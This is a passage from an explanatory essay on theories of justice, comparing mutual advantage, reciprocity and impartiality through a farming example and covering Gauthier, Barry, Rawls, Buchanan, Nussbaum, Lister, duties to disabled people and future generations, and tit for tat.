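Suppose Ida and Jonas can farm a field together and harvest 100 sacks, with Ida doing 60 percent of the work and Jonas 40 percent. They have to agree how to share the crop before they sow. If they can't agree, Ida will farm other land she owns and harvest 40 sacks, while Jonas, who has no other land, will get nothing.

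Agreeing gains them 60 sacks in total, because without a deal they would have only Ida's 40. If both care only about their own sacks and bargain equally well, they split that gain, so Ida gets 70 and Jonas gets 30. If neither had other land, the same bargaining would give them 50 each. Ida's other land is worth 20 sacks to her even if she never ploughs it. This is her threat advantage over Jonas, who would have nothing if the talks broke down.

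Ida can increase her share by threatening harm. Suppose Jonas has 20 sacks in store and believes that Ida will burn them if he turns her down. He would now lose 20 sacks if they failed to agree, so agreeing is worth 80 sacks to the two of them. An equal split of that gain brings Ida to 80 sacks and Jonas to 20, although nobody has done any more work.

If they share in proportion to their work instead, Ida gets 60 and Jonas gets 40, regardless of how much land each owns. This is what many people mean by reciprocity, but it requires measuring what each person contributes. A review of David Johnston's *A Brief History of Justice* points out that the division of labour blurs individual contributions, because what one person can contribute depends on what others contribute. If Jonas guides the plough while Ida leads the ox, the field yields nothing if either is missing. Each could therefore claim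 to have produced all 100 sacks, and counting hours is only one way to settle the matter.

People can also use the idea of reciprocity to support very different policies. Wolff (1996), in *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable*, recalls a journalist announcing in 1985 that there was a new mood of reciprocity in America. Wolff expected to hear about companies giving shares to ordinary employees, which people in Britain were then discussing, but the journalist's example was making people on welfare do community service. Both policies match benefits to burdens, though the first gives workers more while the second asks more of the poor.

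Finally, Ida and Jonas could treat their claims as equal and take 50 sacks each.

Lane (1995), in *Fair Rules, Just Prizes and Equity in Compensation*, quotes Barry's definition of justice as reciprocity, on which any mutually advantageous deal that the parties agree on is just. The mutual advantage view counts the same deals as just, and the two differ only in motive. On Barry's view, people who believe a deal is fair have a reason to keep it besides what they gain. His justice as reciprocity therefore doesn't give the 60/40 split, so the table lists the two kinds of reciprocity separately.

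| Conception | Rule for just terms | Motive for keeping them | Ida and Jonas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual advantage | Any deal that everyone gains from and agrees to | Self-interest | 70/30 |
| Reciprocity, as Barry defines it | The same | A wish to be fair to people who are fair in return | 70/30 |
| Reciprocity, as proportional return | Shares match contributions | The same wish | 60/40 |
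| Impartiality | Whatever people could freely accept as equals | A wish to act on terms that others could also accept | 50/50, unless one of them has a good reason for more |

### Justice as a bargain

The best-known modern defence of the mutual advantage view is *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier. He had to explain which bargain rational people would strike and why they would keep it.

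In Gauthier's bargain, each person first claims the most they could get without driving the other away. Ida claims all 100 sacks, and Jonas claims 60, which would leave Ida the 40 she could get elsewhere. Each then gives up the same fraction of the distance between that claim and their fallback. The distance is 60 for both, so each gives up 30, and they again end up with 70 and 30. But Gauthier excluded from the fallback anything a person had gained by making the other party worse off. Ida's threat to burn the sacks would therefore not count, and neither would her other land if she had driven Jonas off it. If she merely inherited that land, her fallback would still be 40.

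Keeping the bargain is a problem because Ida and Jonas may face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike tit for tat, Gauthier's answer does not depend on future rounds. He distinguishes two ways of being rational. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for herself at each moment, so she cheats whenever she would gain by it. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair and efficient arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs and she gains when everyone does. She doesn't help people she expects to cheat.

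If everyone can see which type everyone else is, two constrained maximisers help each other and get 3 each. In every other pairing both refuse and get 1 each, because a constrained maximiser won't help a straightforward one. A constrained maximiser therefore never does worse than a straightforward one and sometimes does better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with similar payoffs. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would choose to be constrained.

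Critics doubt that people can recognise each other's dispositions so reliably. Gauthier assumed only that they could do better than guess, and an example shows how much better they need to do. Suppose half the people in the valley are constrained. When two of them meet, they recognise each other 80 percent of the time and both help, getting 3 each. When a constrained person meets a straightforward one, she is fooled 20 percent of the time, so she gets 0 and the other gets 5. In all other cases both refuse and get 1 each. Constrained people then average 1.7 and straightforward people 1.4. But if constrained people are fooled 40 percent of the time and the rest stays the same, they average 1.6 and straightforward people 1.8, so cheating is the better strategy.

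With these payoffs, if half the people in the valley are constrained, constraint is in their interest only if they recognise a fellow cooperator at least two and a half times as often as a cheat fools them. If only one person in ten is constrained, they must do so at least six and a half times as often. Constrained people are therefore least likely to benefit from constraint where they are rare, and the theory gives nobody there a self-interested reason to become constrained.

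Critics also question what it means to bind oneself to a disposition. If Ben has brought in Anna's harvest and she is about to leave the valley, Gauthier thinks she should stay to help him, because people with that disposition do better overall. But she already has Ben's help, and it is hard to see why the advantages of the disposition should still move her if she cares only about her own payoff.

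Barry similarly objects to mutual advantage as a whole, because once people have reached an agreement, self-interest gives them a reason to look for ways to break it without getting caught. Cross reports Gauthier's reply that people do better in the long run if others think they are trustworthy, and that by far the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross thinks it is an open question who is right, since that depends on how many people would try to cheat, and finds this a strange way to decide what justice is.

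The terms are a more serious problem. If a reformer persuades Ida to accept 50 sacks instead of 70, she has an incentive to reopen the agreement, because on the mutual advantage view she keeps agreements out of self-interest and she could get more by threatening to leave. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, quotes Barry making this point about any agreement that fails to reflect differences in bargaining power. A defender of mutual advantage can't simply disregard those differences, because the stronger party would then lose the motive for keeping the agreement. Binmore accepts something like this consequence when he describes fairness as a way of balancing power.

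Nielsen thinks justice as mutual advantage has intolerable consequences, since people facing starvation may rationally accept subsistence wages, send their children to work in harsh conditions or even sell themselves into slavery. Defenders of mutual advantage can reply that the strong rarely gain from driving such hard bargains, because the weak are unlikely to keep them. Nielsen calls this a chancy empirical claim and says the bargains would be unjust even if both sides gained. He concludes that a theory of mutual advantage can give people prudent reasons for behaving justly but can't determine what justice is.

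### Gibbard and Rawls on fair return

In Gibbard's alternative, as Lister describes it, a person pursues her own aims within a commitment, held on principle and not as a strategy, to treat well those who treat her well. If Anna is like this, she stays to help Ben because he helped her, even though she will never see him again. But she isn't a pure altruist, since she would owe no such return to a man who had refused to help her.

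Gibbard found this idea in the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls assumed that "each person's willingness to contribute is contingent upon the contribution of others", even among people with a sense of justice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he placed reciprocity between impartiality and mutual advantage. He used impartiality to mean altruism, being moved by the general good, and mutual advantage to mean that everyone gains compared with their present or expected situation, however unjust it is. Reciprocity requires that everyone who does their part gains compared with a benchmark of equality.

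The verdict on Ida and Jonas's 70/30 split depends on the benchmark. Compared with the 40 and 0 they would get without an agreement, the split gives each of them 30 more. Compared with 50 each, it gives Ida 20 more at Jonas's expense. But Rawls's benchmark of equal shares allows some inequalities. If a larger share would lead Ida to drain the field, and this raised the harvest to 130 sacks, a split of 70 for her and 60 for him would leave both better off than an equal split of 100.

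*The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in its entry *Advantage, mutual vs. reciprocal* (2015), explains the attitude behind the benchmark. Citizens want to advance their own good, but because they see each other as free and equal and acknowledge each other's reasonable claims, they don't need to extract everything that rational bargaining could get them. Ida, for example, knows that Jonas has nowhere else to go but doesn't use this to bargain for more.

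Rawls uses "impartiality" to mean altruistic devotion to the general good. Barry's impartial people have aims of their own and look for rules that others could also accept, which is close to what Rawls calls reciprocity.

### Barry's objection to reciprocity

Barry argues that justice as reciprocity joins a fair motive to an unfair rule. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. On justice as reciprocity, any terms that the parties gain from and agree to are just.
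2. When bargaining power is unequal, people can agree to terms that are unfair.
3. The theory relies on people's wish to act fairly to make them keep the terms.
4. A wish to act fairly gives nobody a reason to keep unfair terms.
5. A theory of justice must supply a motive for keeping whatever terms it counts as just.

If all five are true, some terms are just under the theory, but it gives nobody a reason to keep them, so it fails Barry's test. Jonas might keep to 70/30 because he needs the 30 sacks, but that is self-interest. If he complies only because he wants to treat Ida fairly, he has no reason to continue once he sees that she got her extra 20 sacks because he had no land.

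But people often don't see this. If everyone in the valley thinks that owners of other land should get more, Jonas may sincerely believe that 70/30 is fair and so keep to it. Sugden's account of conventions suggests that this is common. A society might then stay together on the theory's terms for centuries, but only because people believed something false about those terms, and Barry's argument could undo that belief.

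Gibbard and Rawls can reply better by rejecting the first step. Lister reports that the philosopher Samuel Freeman defends Rawls this way. Rawls sometimes spoke of justice as mutual advantage, but he always meant benefit measured from a fair baseline. With such a baseline, the rule no longer counts 70/30 as just, so Ida and Jonas can keep the terms out of a wish to be fair.

Barry agrees that "the baseline must itself be fair", and adds that the parties must be well informed and well matched. But he thinks this concession abandons the theory. Terms then count as just only if equally well-placed people could freely agree on them, which is nearly his own definition of impartial justice. Nielsen similarly objects that fair reciprocity is either too indeterminate to be useful or no different from mutual advantage.

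Barry seems right about the rule but not about the motive. Suppose Ida and Jonas agree on equal shares because they accept each other as equals. Ida may still keep to the agreement only as long as Jonas does, and because he does. Reciprocity is then a condition on a duty that has some other source, which differs both from bargaining and from treating everyone impartially whatever they do. So a theory can take its terms from impartiality and its motive from reciprocity without the inconsistency that Barry describes. A fair baseline does not answer his further objection that a theory based on returning like for like leaves out people who have nothing to return.

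### What an equal baseline leaves open

Rawls thought reciprocity supports his *difference principle*, which calls for sharing income and wealth in the way that most benefits the least advantaged. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, examines whether the principle follows from reciprocity and argues that Rawls's own argument for it fails.

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, and its government chooses how heavily to tax high earners. If it taxes away all differences in income, people have little reason to train for or take on demanding work, and everyone is poor. As it lowers the tax, both groups gain at first. Beyond some point, the better-off group keeps gaining while the worse-off group loses, because the government has less to redistribute. The incomes below are invented to illustrate Rawls's curve.

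| Tax on high earners | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High enough to make incomes equal | 10 | 10 |
| Best for the worse-off group | 30 | 20 |
| Best for average income | 45 | 17 |
| Best for the better-off group | 50 | 11 |

The difference principle selects 30/20. Rawls thought its strongest rival was a principle that maximises the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. If 17 is above the minimum, that principle selects 45/17.

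Rawls argued that the two groups would start from equality, at 10/10, and lower the tax as long as both gained. They would stop at 30/20, because after that one group can gain only if the other loses. Otsuka objects that this result depends on the order in which the groups consider the options. If they compare 10/10 directly with 45/17, both gain by choosing 45/17, and the better-off group would then lose 15 by moving from there to 30/20. The rows represent different rates of tax, so the groups have no reason to consider them in order or to start with the highest.

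Rawls also pointed out that 30/20 is the only arrangement on the curve in which the better-off are not better off to the detriment of the worse-off. Otsuka accepts this as long as the same people make up the worse-off group at every rate. But this condition is stronger than requiring that everyone gain compared with equality, which 30/20, 45/17 and 50/11 all satisfy. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but with a more personal kind of reciprocity, which considers whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been.

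His criticism reveals a gap in the reply to Barry. Measuring gains from a baseline of equality removes people's threat advantage, but it doesn't determine how to divide the gains. If each group has 10 under equality, a 50/11 split gives the better-off group a gain of 40 and the worse-off group a gain of 1. The folk theorem left a similar range of possible terms between Adam and Eve.

In *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, Lloyd (2025) uses the idea of mutual gain to answer an objection by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen argued that Rawls's theory is inconsistent in allowing talented people to demand extra pay. If they can do productive work with a bonus, they can also do it without one, and the government could then give the bonus to the poor. The bonus is necessary only because they refuse to work without it, much as a ransom is necessary only because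 a kidnapper demands it. In a just society, Cohen concluded, people would choose their work in an egalitarian spirit and not out of self-interest.

Lloyd replies that Cohen mistakes the purpose of the difference principle. Cohen takes its purpose to be the greatest possible benefit for the worst-off, while Rawls described it as a principle of mutual benefit. In one of Lloyd's examples, waiters and restroom attendants at a nightclub get bigger tips when Zelda sings. If she takes extra shifts for a wage that just covers her additional childcare, they gain and she doesn't. A principle of mutual benefit requires that she gain too, so it requires an incentive that Cohen would forbid. Lloyd adds that Rawls meant the principle for judging the prospects that a society's institutions give people in different positions over time, not for individual citizens to consult when deciding how much to work.

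This answers the charge of inconsistency if Lloyd has the purpose right, but it doesn't settle how much Zelda may ask for. Suppose her childcare costs $80 a shift. She benefits from a wage of either $81 or $150. Even if the club takes the difference out of the waiters' pay, the waiters may still be better off than when somebody else sings. Mutual benefit permits either wage, so something else has to decide between them.

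### Terms that nobody could reasonably reject

Barry's theory of justice as impartiality is meant to decide such cases. Cross explains that it starts from the moral equality of human beings. People who get the least of something must be able to see a justification for the inequality, and it isn't enough to tell them that others are doing very well.

Barry combines these ideas in a test taken from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Rules are just if nobody could reasonably reject them, assuming everyone wanted rules that other people with the same wish could also accept. Unlike the parties in Rawls's original position, people in Barry's version know their own talents and circumstances, because Barry thinks agreement has no real meaning otherwise. Each person can object on their own behalf, so a rule that benefits 95 percent of people at the expense of the other 5 percent doesn't pass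 merely because the winners outnumber the losers.

Jonas can reject 70/30 under this test, since the only reason Ida can give for the extra 20 sacks is that he has no land. Whether he must accept 60/40 is less clear. If he works less because he prefers to sleep late, Ida can reasonably reject equal shares. If a bad back slows him down, he can object that 60/40 gives him less because of it, and she can answer that she is the one doing the work. Lane insists that impartiality is not the same as equality and sometimes requires treating people differently. Barry could accept this, since one can show equal concern for two people without giving them the same amount.

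But the test gives no answer unless we already know which objections are reasonable. The philosopher Richard Arneson complains that it amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules that have the best moral reasons behind them. Cross replies that Barry's premises narrow the question considerably. Nobody in the imagined agreement may insist that the rules favour their own idea of a good life, because no such idea is certain enough to impose on others. Cross also stresses that the agreement is only a convenient way to organise arguments we could have without it. *Contractual Justice* (Barry 1996), a reply to critics, similarly treats being just and passing the test as equivalent, without claiming that passing the test makes a rule just.

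Barry's case for impartiality depends mainly on the premise of equality. Matt Matravers, another critic, argues that the case for impartiality over mutual advantage succeeds only with a substantial commitment to human equality, and Barry accepts that he is showing what follows for people who already have that commitment. He therefore has little to offer a powerful man who denies that the weak are his equals. Gauthier at least tries to give that man a reason to cooperate, though the reason no longer applies once the man doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

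### Whether one conception has to win

Wolff doubts that these three conceptions need to compete, and he would keep all three. He questions why a theory of justice must say anything about motives. He thinks that mutual advantage might pass Barry's test anyway, because a society can survive some cheating as long as it doesn't spread. Cross answers the point about motives by saying that justice matters because it can take people beyond their self-interest, so a theory that gives them no reason to act on it serves no purpose.

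Albert Weale, a political theorist, thinks justice can involve both mutual advantage and impartiality. But *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* argues that the two are incompatible and that Barry's position is better than Gauthier's.

The three conceptions conflict as answers to one question, since Jonas can't be owed both 30 sacks and 50. But they often agree. If he and Ida each had land worth 20 sacks and each did half the work, bargaining, proportional return and equal claims would all give each of them 50. The conceptions disagree when one person has more power or contributes more, and a pluralist then needs a way to decide which one applies. Ida would choose bargaining and Jonas would choose equal claims, because each would get the most that way. To keep threat advantage from settling that choice too, the pluralist needs a reason that both could accept as equals, and so relies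 on impartiality.

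## What is owed to those who cannot repay or retaliate

Jonas owns no land, but he can plough, so Ida does better with him than without him. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asked what we would owe to beings who had no such bargaining power. He imagined a rational species that lived among humans but was so weak in body and mind that it couldn't resist us or make us feel its resentment, however badly we treated it. He thought humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

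Hume thought that the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they bind nobody where they serve no purpose. After a shipwreck, for example, survivors may grab whatever will save them, whoever owned it before. He also imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to resist us. Rules protecting them would be pointless in his view, since the strong would suffer no inconvenience from breaking them. But a rule against robbing the creatures would be useful to them. Hume can ignore this only because he has already left them out of the public whose interests count. Dealings between such unequal parties, he says, "could not be called society".

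His example suggests a general argument:

1. We owe justice only to those who can choose to benefit or harm us according to how we treat them.
2. Some people, and animals, cannot do this.
3. Therefore we owe them no justice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. It leaves room for kindness, but Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that the kindness Hume describes is poor protection. Hume thought that suffering anywhere can move us, but that we act mostly for people close to us. He recognised a few duties of kindness, such as a parent's duty to care for a child and a rich person's duty to share with the needy. Beyond these, he thought that humane acts make us admirable but that we do no wrong by not doing them. The creatures who most need protection would therefore depend on the goodwill of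 the people they need protection from.

### Where the return breaks down

The prospect of a return protects someone only if she can do something that matters to us, she can make it depend on how we treat her, and her response can reach us. The groups that people usually compare to Hume's creatures do not all fail the same condition.

| Group | Can do enough good or harm to matter | Can make it depend on how others treat them | Response can reach us |
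| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severely disabled people | Sometimes not | Usually, except with the severest cognitive disabilities | Yes |
| Animals | Yes | Not by agreement | Yes |
| Future generations | Yes, to one another | Yes | No |
| Powerless strangers | Yes, to one another | Yes | Not while they are too weak or too far away |

Most disabled people work, trade and stand up for themselves, so the argument concerns only a minority. A man who needs constant care from birth may give his family affection and company, and if he understands how others treat him, he can resent it and complain. But he will never produce as much as his care uses up.

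An ox contributes a great deal by pulling the plough, but it can't refuse to work until the farmer promises it a shorter day. The Greek philosopher Epicurus concluded that nothing is just or unjust in dealings with creatures that can't make contracts not to harm one another. Hume also thought that humans plainly stand to animals as we would to his imagined species.

People born two hundred years from now will be as rational, strong and resentful as we are, and could reward or punish us if we were still alive. They may condemn us, but that gives us a reason to behave well only if we already care what they will think.

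Powerless strangers have all the abilities that reciprocity requires, but their response cannot affect us. That can change quickly, when a trade route opens or they find an ally with an army. Hume thought that the boundaries of justice widen in this way, as separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual convenience. He also thought that a civilised nation at war with people who observed no rules should drop its own, which conflicts with the modern ban on reprisals against civilians. If what we owe people depends on whether they can repay or retaliate, two peoples with the same needs, who have treated us equally well, can have different claims on us because one of them has bought guns.

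Hume himself noticed how easily the strong misjudge who is powerless. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals, and to throw off justice and even humanity. So when Europeans stopped thinking they owed these people justice, they also stopped showing them the gentleness that was supposed to remain.

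### Claims that don't depend on power

Allen Buchanan attacked the first premise in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990; reprinted in part in Farrelly, *Contemporary Political Theory*, 2004). He calls the power to contribute and the power to harm *strategic capacities*, because people can use them to influence others who care only about themselves. Reciprocity-based theories make a person's rights depend on having such capacities. *Subject-centred* theories base rights on other features of the person, such as her needs, whether or not those features give her any influence.

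Reciprocity-based theories can be selfish or fair-minded. Gauthier's is selfish, and under it people who can't contribute have nothing to bargain with. In the fair-minded form, people who benefit from others' work owe something in return, but only to those who work. Buchanan distinguishes both from a much more modest claim, that people who contribute to a voluntary venture may keep its product. If Anna and Ben build a cider press together, they needn't share the cider with a neighbour who did nothing, but it doesn't follow that a neighbour who can't work has no claim to food.

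Buchanan points out that if all moral rights rested on the ability to contribute, testing the effects of bullets on people who can't contribute would violate nobody's rights. Gauthier admits that care for the handicapped is a problem for his theory. A defender could accept these results and say that our intuitions are mistaken, but Buchanan has another objection that doesn't depend on those intuitions.

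He points out that who can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. Mild intellectual disability combined with dyslexia may shut a person out of an economy that runs on written contracts, but it might be no great handicap among hunter-gatherers. Suppose Lena, who can't read, farms in the valley for years on spoken agreements. Then the other farmers switch to complicated written ones, which let them plan better and raise their harvests, and nobody will work with her. Since she now has nothing to offer, the reciprocity view gives her no claim to a share of the larger harvests. Whether the others wronged her by switching is surely a question of justice, but a theory that starts with whoever can contribute under the present arrangements gives us no way to answer it.

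This objection also weakens the second premise, because the people who gain from excluding Lena helped make it true of her. It does not show that the valley must go back to spoken agreements. Buchanan and three colleagues later compared full inclusion to a family that plays only card games a small child can follow, and gets tired of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) replies that a society plays many games at once. Some can be open to everyone, others can change a little to let more people in, and nobody, however clever, can play them all.

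In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Schmidtz (2012) considers Buchanan's objection and argues that reciprocity is at the core of a just society, but that no single principle is more than one element of justice. This position is reasonable, but it drops the word "only" from the first premise, which Hume's argument needs.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum traced the problem to the whole social contract tradition in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Its theorists imagine people of roughly equal powers who agree on rules because each expects to gain. Nussbaum objects that they treat who chooses the rules and whose interests the rules should serve as the same question. A baby can't help choose a society's principles, but that is no reason for those who do to ignore her interests.

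Nussbaum starts instead from what a creature needs to live with dignity. She lists *capabilities*, the things people are really able to do or be, such as moving from place to place or forming close relationships, and holds that a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each. On her view, a wheelchair user has a claim to ramps because she needs to get about, even if she can do nothing in return for the people who pay for them. Nussbaum extends justice to animals too, and what an animal is owed depends on the kind of life its species leads.

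Nussbaum's approach covers the people and animals whom Hume's argument leaves out, but the minimum is hard to set. No amount of help would bring people with some impairments up to it, and a society that kept trying might have little left for anything else. Lister adds that including everyone may make justice less demanding in other ways, since Nussbaum accepts that it might mean replacing Rawls's difference principle with an "ample social minimum". She also admits that once mutual advantage no longer explains why people cooperate, she needs a fuller account of what would keep them doing so, which defenders of reciprocity think they already have.

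### Reciprocity for people who can give little back

According to Lister, Rawls held that we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not they are strong or productive. This capacity is roughly an ability to understand fair terms and act on them. The people covered include distant strangers, however weak they are, people whose disabilities are purely physical, and future people, since they will have the ability when they live. Buchanan therefore classes Rawls's theory as subject-centred.

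Rawls's theory gives much less guidance about animals and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Rawls wrote that the capacity for a sense of justice is sufficient for a claim to justice, and left open whether it is necessary. Even if it were necessary, he thought, withholding justice from those who lack the capacity would be unwise, because "the risk to just institutions would be too great". Lister calls this reason pragmatic rather than principled. It protects a severely disabled woman because a society that started excluding people might not know where to stop, so it doesn't explain what we owe her in particular.

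Rawls also made it harder for his original position to produce rules that help disabled people, because the parties know that the people they represent will be able to cooperate fully throughout their adult lives. He set permanent disability aside for later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves the parties with no self-interested reason to pay for ramps or carers. Henry Richardson proposed dropping the assumption, so that anyone might turn out to be disabled. Nussbaum replied that this would largely solve the problem, but that a theory without reciprocity or roughly equal powers would no longer be a contract theory. In *Justice through trust* (2005), Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis keep the contract but model it on building trust instead of hard bargaining, so that it includes people who can't bargain.

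In *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005), Becker concluded that even a "tough crowd" of selfish contractors would agree to provide for disability, because they know that they, or people they love, may need the help. Suppose every farmer in the valley runs a 1 in 20 risk of an injury that would leave them needing 40 sacks of grain in support. If each puts 2 sacks into a common store, it can support everyone who is injured, so a selfish farmer has good reason to join.

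A woman disabled since birth is a different case, because she already needs the 40 sacks. According to Cai's *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice* (2018), Barry called such people "chronic bad risks" and conceded that mutual aid does not extend to them. Becker's mention of loved ones partly solves this problem. A couple who want children don't know whether their child will be disabled, so they have reason to join a scheme that covers children from birth. But the scheme then covers the child because her parents care about her. If she has no parents and nobody else in the scheme cares about her, the farmers have no selfish reason to let her in.

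Becker's requirement that a return be proportional can also be read generously. As Cai explains, people can take it to mean an equal sacrifice instead of an equal benefit. On that reading, a man who can manage only an hour's light work has fully reciprocated if the hour takes as much out of him as a day's harvesting takes out of Ben. This helps many disabled people, though not those who can do nothing. Cai thinks that the norm can change, and that institutions for sharing risks may teach people to accept a more generous version. If so, people's attachment to reciprocity is a weaker obstacle to including everyone than Rawls supposed. But showing that a society could sustain such inclusion doesn't show that it is obliged to.

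### Lister's limiting condition

Lister's condition on duties to share fairly excludes people who are unwilling to do their part but not people who are unable to, because only the unwilling fail to treat others as equals. A severely disabled man who produces nothing does not disrespect anyone, so he keeps his claim to a share of what society produces, on top of any claim he has to be rescued from distress.

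Lister explains that a duty to rescue someone is unconditional because it responds to that person's situation in itself, whereas a duty to share fairly responds to how someone's position compares with mine. If we are both comfortable, the inequality between us matters mainly for what it expresses about our relationship. Lister thinks fairness requires a society to provide the services and changes that let disabled people take part in social life, but not to spend everything it has on ever smaller gains for its most disabled member. Without those services and changes, disabled people would constantly depend on particular people's goodwill, as Hume's creatures did when they held their possessions only by permission.

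Lister's condition has more effect with strangers. In *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* he argues that we have an unconditional duty to help set up just global institutions, but no duty to share fairly on our own where no such institutions exist. On his view, a rich country can't excuse itself by saying that other rich countries don't share, because what matters is whether the poor countries would share fairly if they were the rich ones. But nobody knows what a poor country would do if it were rich, and a government that wants to keep its money can always assume the worst. Duties of aid and non-harm don't depend on what the poor country would do.

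Lister accepts that we can't owe justice to beings wholly incapable of mutual recognition, except perhaps those who will develop the ability or once had it. He thinks we still owe them humanity, which includes not causing pointless suffering. Hume reached the same conclusion about animals, but Lister's argument doesn't depend on how strong they are, and he treats humanity as a duty. Many people will accept that an ox has no claim to a fair share of the harvest it ploughed for, but will find it harder to accept the same of a woman who has had the mind of a small baby all her life. Lister can't distinguish her from the ox by her abilities, so he would need another reason to treat her differently, such as her being human or somebody's daughter, and that would have nothing to do with reciprocity.

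Philosophers still disagree about how much reciprocity can justify. In *A centralidade da reciprocidade em Rawls*, Moura and Cipriani (2026) use Lister's reading to defend Rawls against Nussbaum and Barry. They argue that reciprocity in Rawls means being able to justify arrangements to one another rather than trading benefits. Lister's book-length version of the theory also applies the limiting condition to future generations, according to New Books Network. Thrasher (2026) reviewed the book for *Ethics* and called reading it "a charmingly nostalgic experience". Barry, Buchanan and Gibbard all published their main contributions to the debate between 1989 and 1995.

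### Passing benefits forward

People who will live after us can't benefit us, but we have received a great deal from people who lived before us and can't repay them. Perhaps we should benefit our successors in return. The Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries calls this *descending reciprocity*, in which each generation owes the next at least as much as it received from the last.

Barry doubted that receiving a benefit creates such a debt. He argued that if a stranger offers me a toffee apple and I enjoy it, I don't acquire even a slight duty to hand out toffee apples to other people. One can reply that our ancestors' gifts were different because they may have been meant for later generations too. If a woman builds stone terraces to hold the soil on a hillside and means them for all her descendants, a grandson who sells off the stones takes something that was only partly his. That seems right,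 but it changes the argument, because the grandson's wrong now depends on the share that later people had in the terraces all along, rather than on a debt he incurred by receiving them.

The difference is clearer in a first generation. Suppose settlers who have inherited nothing arrive in an empty valley. Under descending reciprocity they owe their children nothing, so they may exhaust the soil in a single lifetime. Their children will then have received nothing useful and will owe nothing in turn. Everyone alive has inherited at least a language and some skills, but many particular things have a first generation. The first people to produce nuclear waste had not benefited from their ancestors' careful storage of it, and they still had a duty to store it safely.

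The rule that each generation should pass on as much as it received also has odd implications. If one generation inherits land that yields 100 sacks a head and damages it so badly that it yields 60, the next has to pass on only 60. If a generous generation raises the yield to 150, the rule requires its successors to keep it there, even if that takes much harder work than it required of their ancestors. The rule is also ambiguous when the population grows, because "as much as we received" could mean the same total or the same amount per person. If fifty people inherit fields that yield 500 sacks and have a hundred children between them, leaving the same fields gives each child 5 sacks, half of what each parent had. Giving each child 10 would mean doubling the harvest.

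In practice neighbouring generations overlap, so some ordinary reciprocity is possible between them. Middle-aged farmers can look after their old parents if the parents kept the terraces in good repair, and neglect them if they didn't. Each generation then has a selfish reason to maintain the terraces, and this can continue indefinitely without anyone caring about the distant future. But children can only respond to damage they discover while their parents are alive. If a buried poison started to leak after two hundred years, the people who buried it would already be dead and couldn't be punished.

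Barry's own solution was to limit reciprocity to exchange. He argued that a separate principle of equal access has to settle who should have the resources that people start with. Cai reports that this principle would give disabled people a claim, and it also works for later generations. No generation made the soil or the oil, so none has earned a better claim to them than the next. A generation that burns the oil should therefore make up for it, perhaps by leaving better technology. The first settlers have the same duty as everyone else, although the principle may not settle how much of the repair a generation that inherits a ruined valley has to do.

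In his later work, Rawls argues that a generation should save at the rate it would want all earlier generations to have followed, if it chose that rate without knowing its place in the sequence. How much it owes does not depend on what its ancestors actually saved, so even the first generation must save, though nobody saved for it.

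## Whether reciprocal treatment is a reliable guide to what people are owed

Rawls's savings rule ignores what earlier generations did. The opposite rule, treating people as they have treated you, has more appeal between people who can respond to each other.

### Tit for tat and the Golden Rule

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) asked whether tit for tat is a moral strategy as well as an effective one. He compared it with the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would have them treat us. Each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would most like the other to cooperate unconditionally, so Axelrod thought the Golden Rule recommends unconditional cooperation. He objected that cooperating unconditionally gives the other player an incentive to exploit you, and that the exploiter will later deal with other people. If Anna helps Ben every year although he never helps her, she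 loses her own crop and leaves Carl and Dora to deal with a man who has learned that he can get help without giving any.

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, made a similar point with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Some birds get dangerous ticks on top of their heads, where they can't remove them themselves. Suckers groom any bird that needs it, while cheats accept grooming and never give it. Grudgers in effect play grim trigger, grooming strangers but never again grooming a bird that has cheated them. If there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats take over, even if the ticks then kill them all. Grudgers can keep the cheats out if they start in large enough numbers. Mackie remarked that a grudger is "rather like you and me", and that suckers behave much as Socrates and Jesus told people to behave. Saints therefore endanger the grudgers,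 just as indiscriminate helpers endanger reciprocators in the simulations.

With the farmers' payoffs and a *w* of 0.9, a cheat earns 50 from a saint and 14 from a grudger over a whole relationship, while a grudger earns 30 from either. A few cheats who move into a valley of saints and grudgers will therefore do better than the grudgers, and multiply, if more than four in nine residents are saints.

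Axelrod added that a person who plays tit for tat asks no more for herself than she will concede to others. She also helps strangers, because making exploitation unprofitable leaves fewer exploiters for them to meet. He admitted that an eye for an eye is "rough justice" and suggested returning only nine tenths of a tit for a tat, an idea similar to generous tit for tat. He thought that where a central authority can enforce the rules, a punishment need not hurt as much as the offence did.

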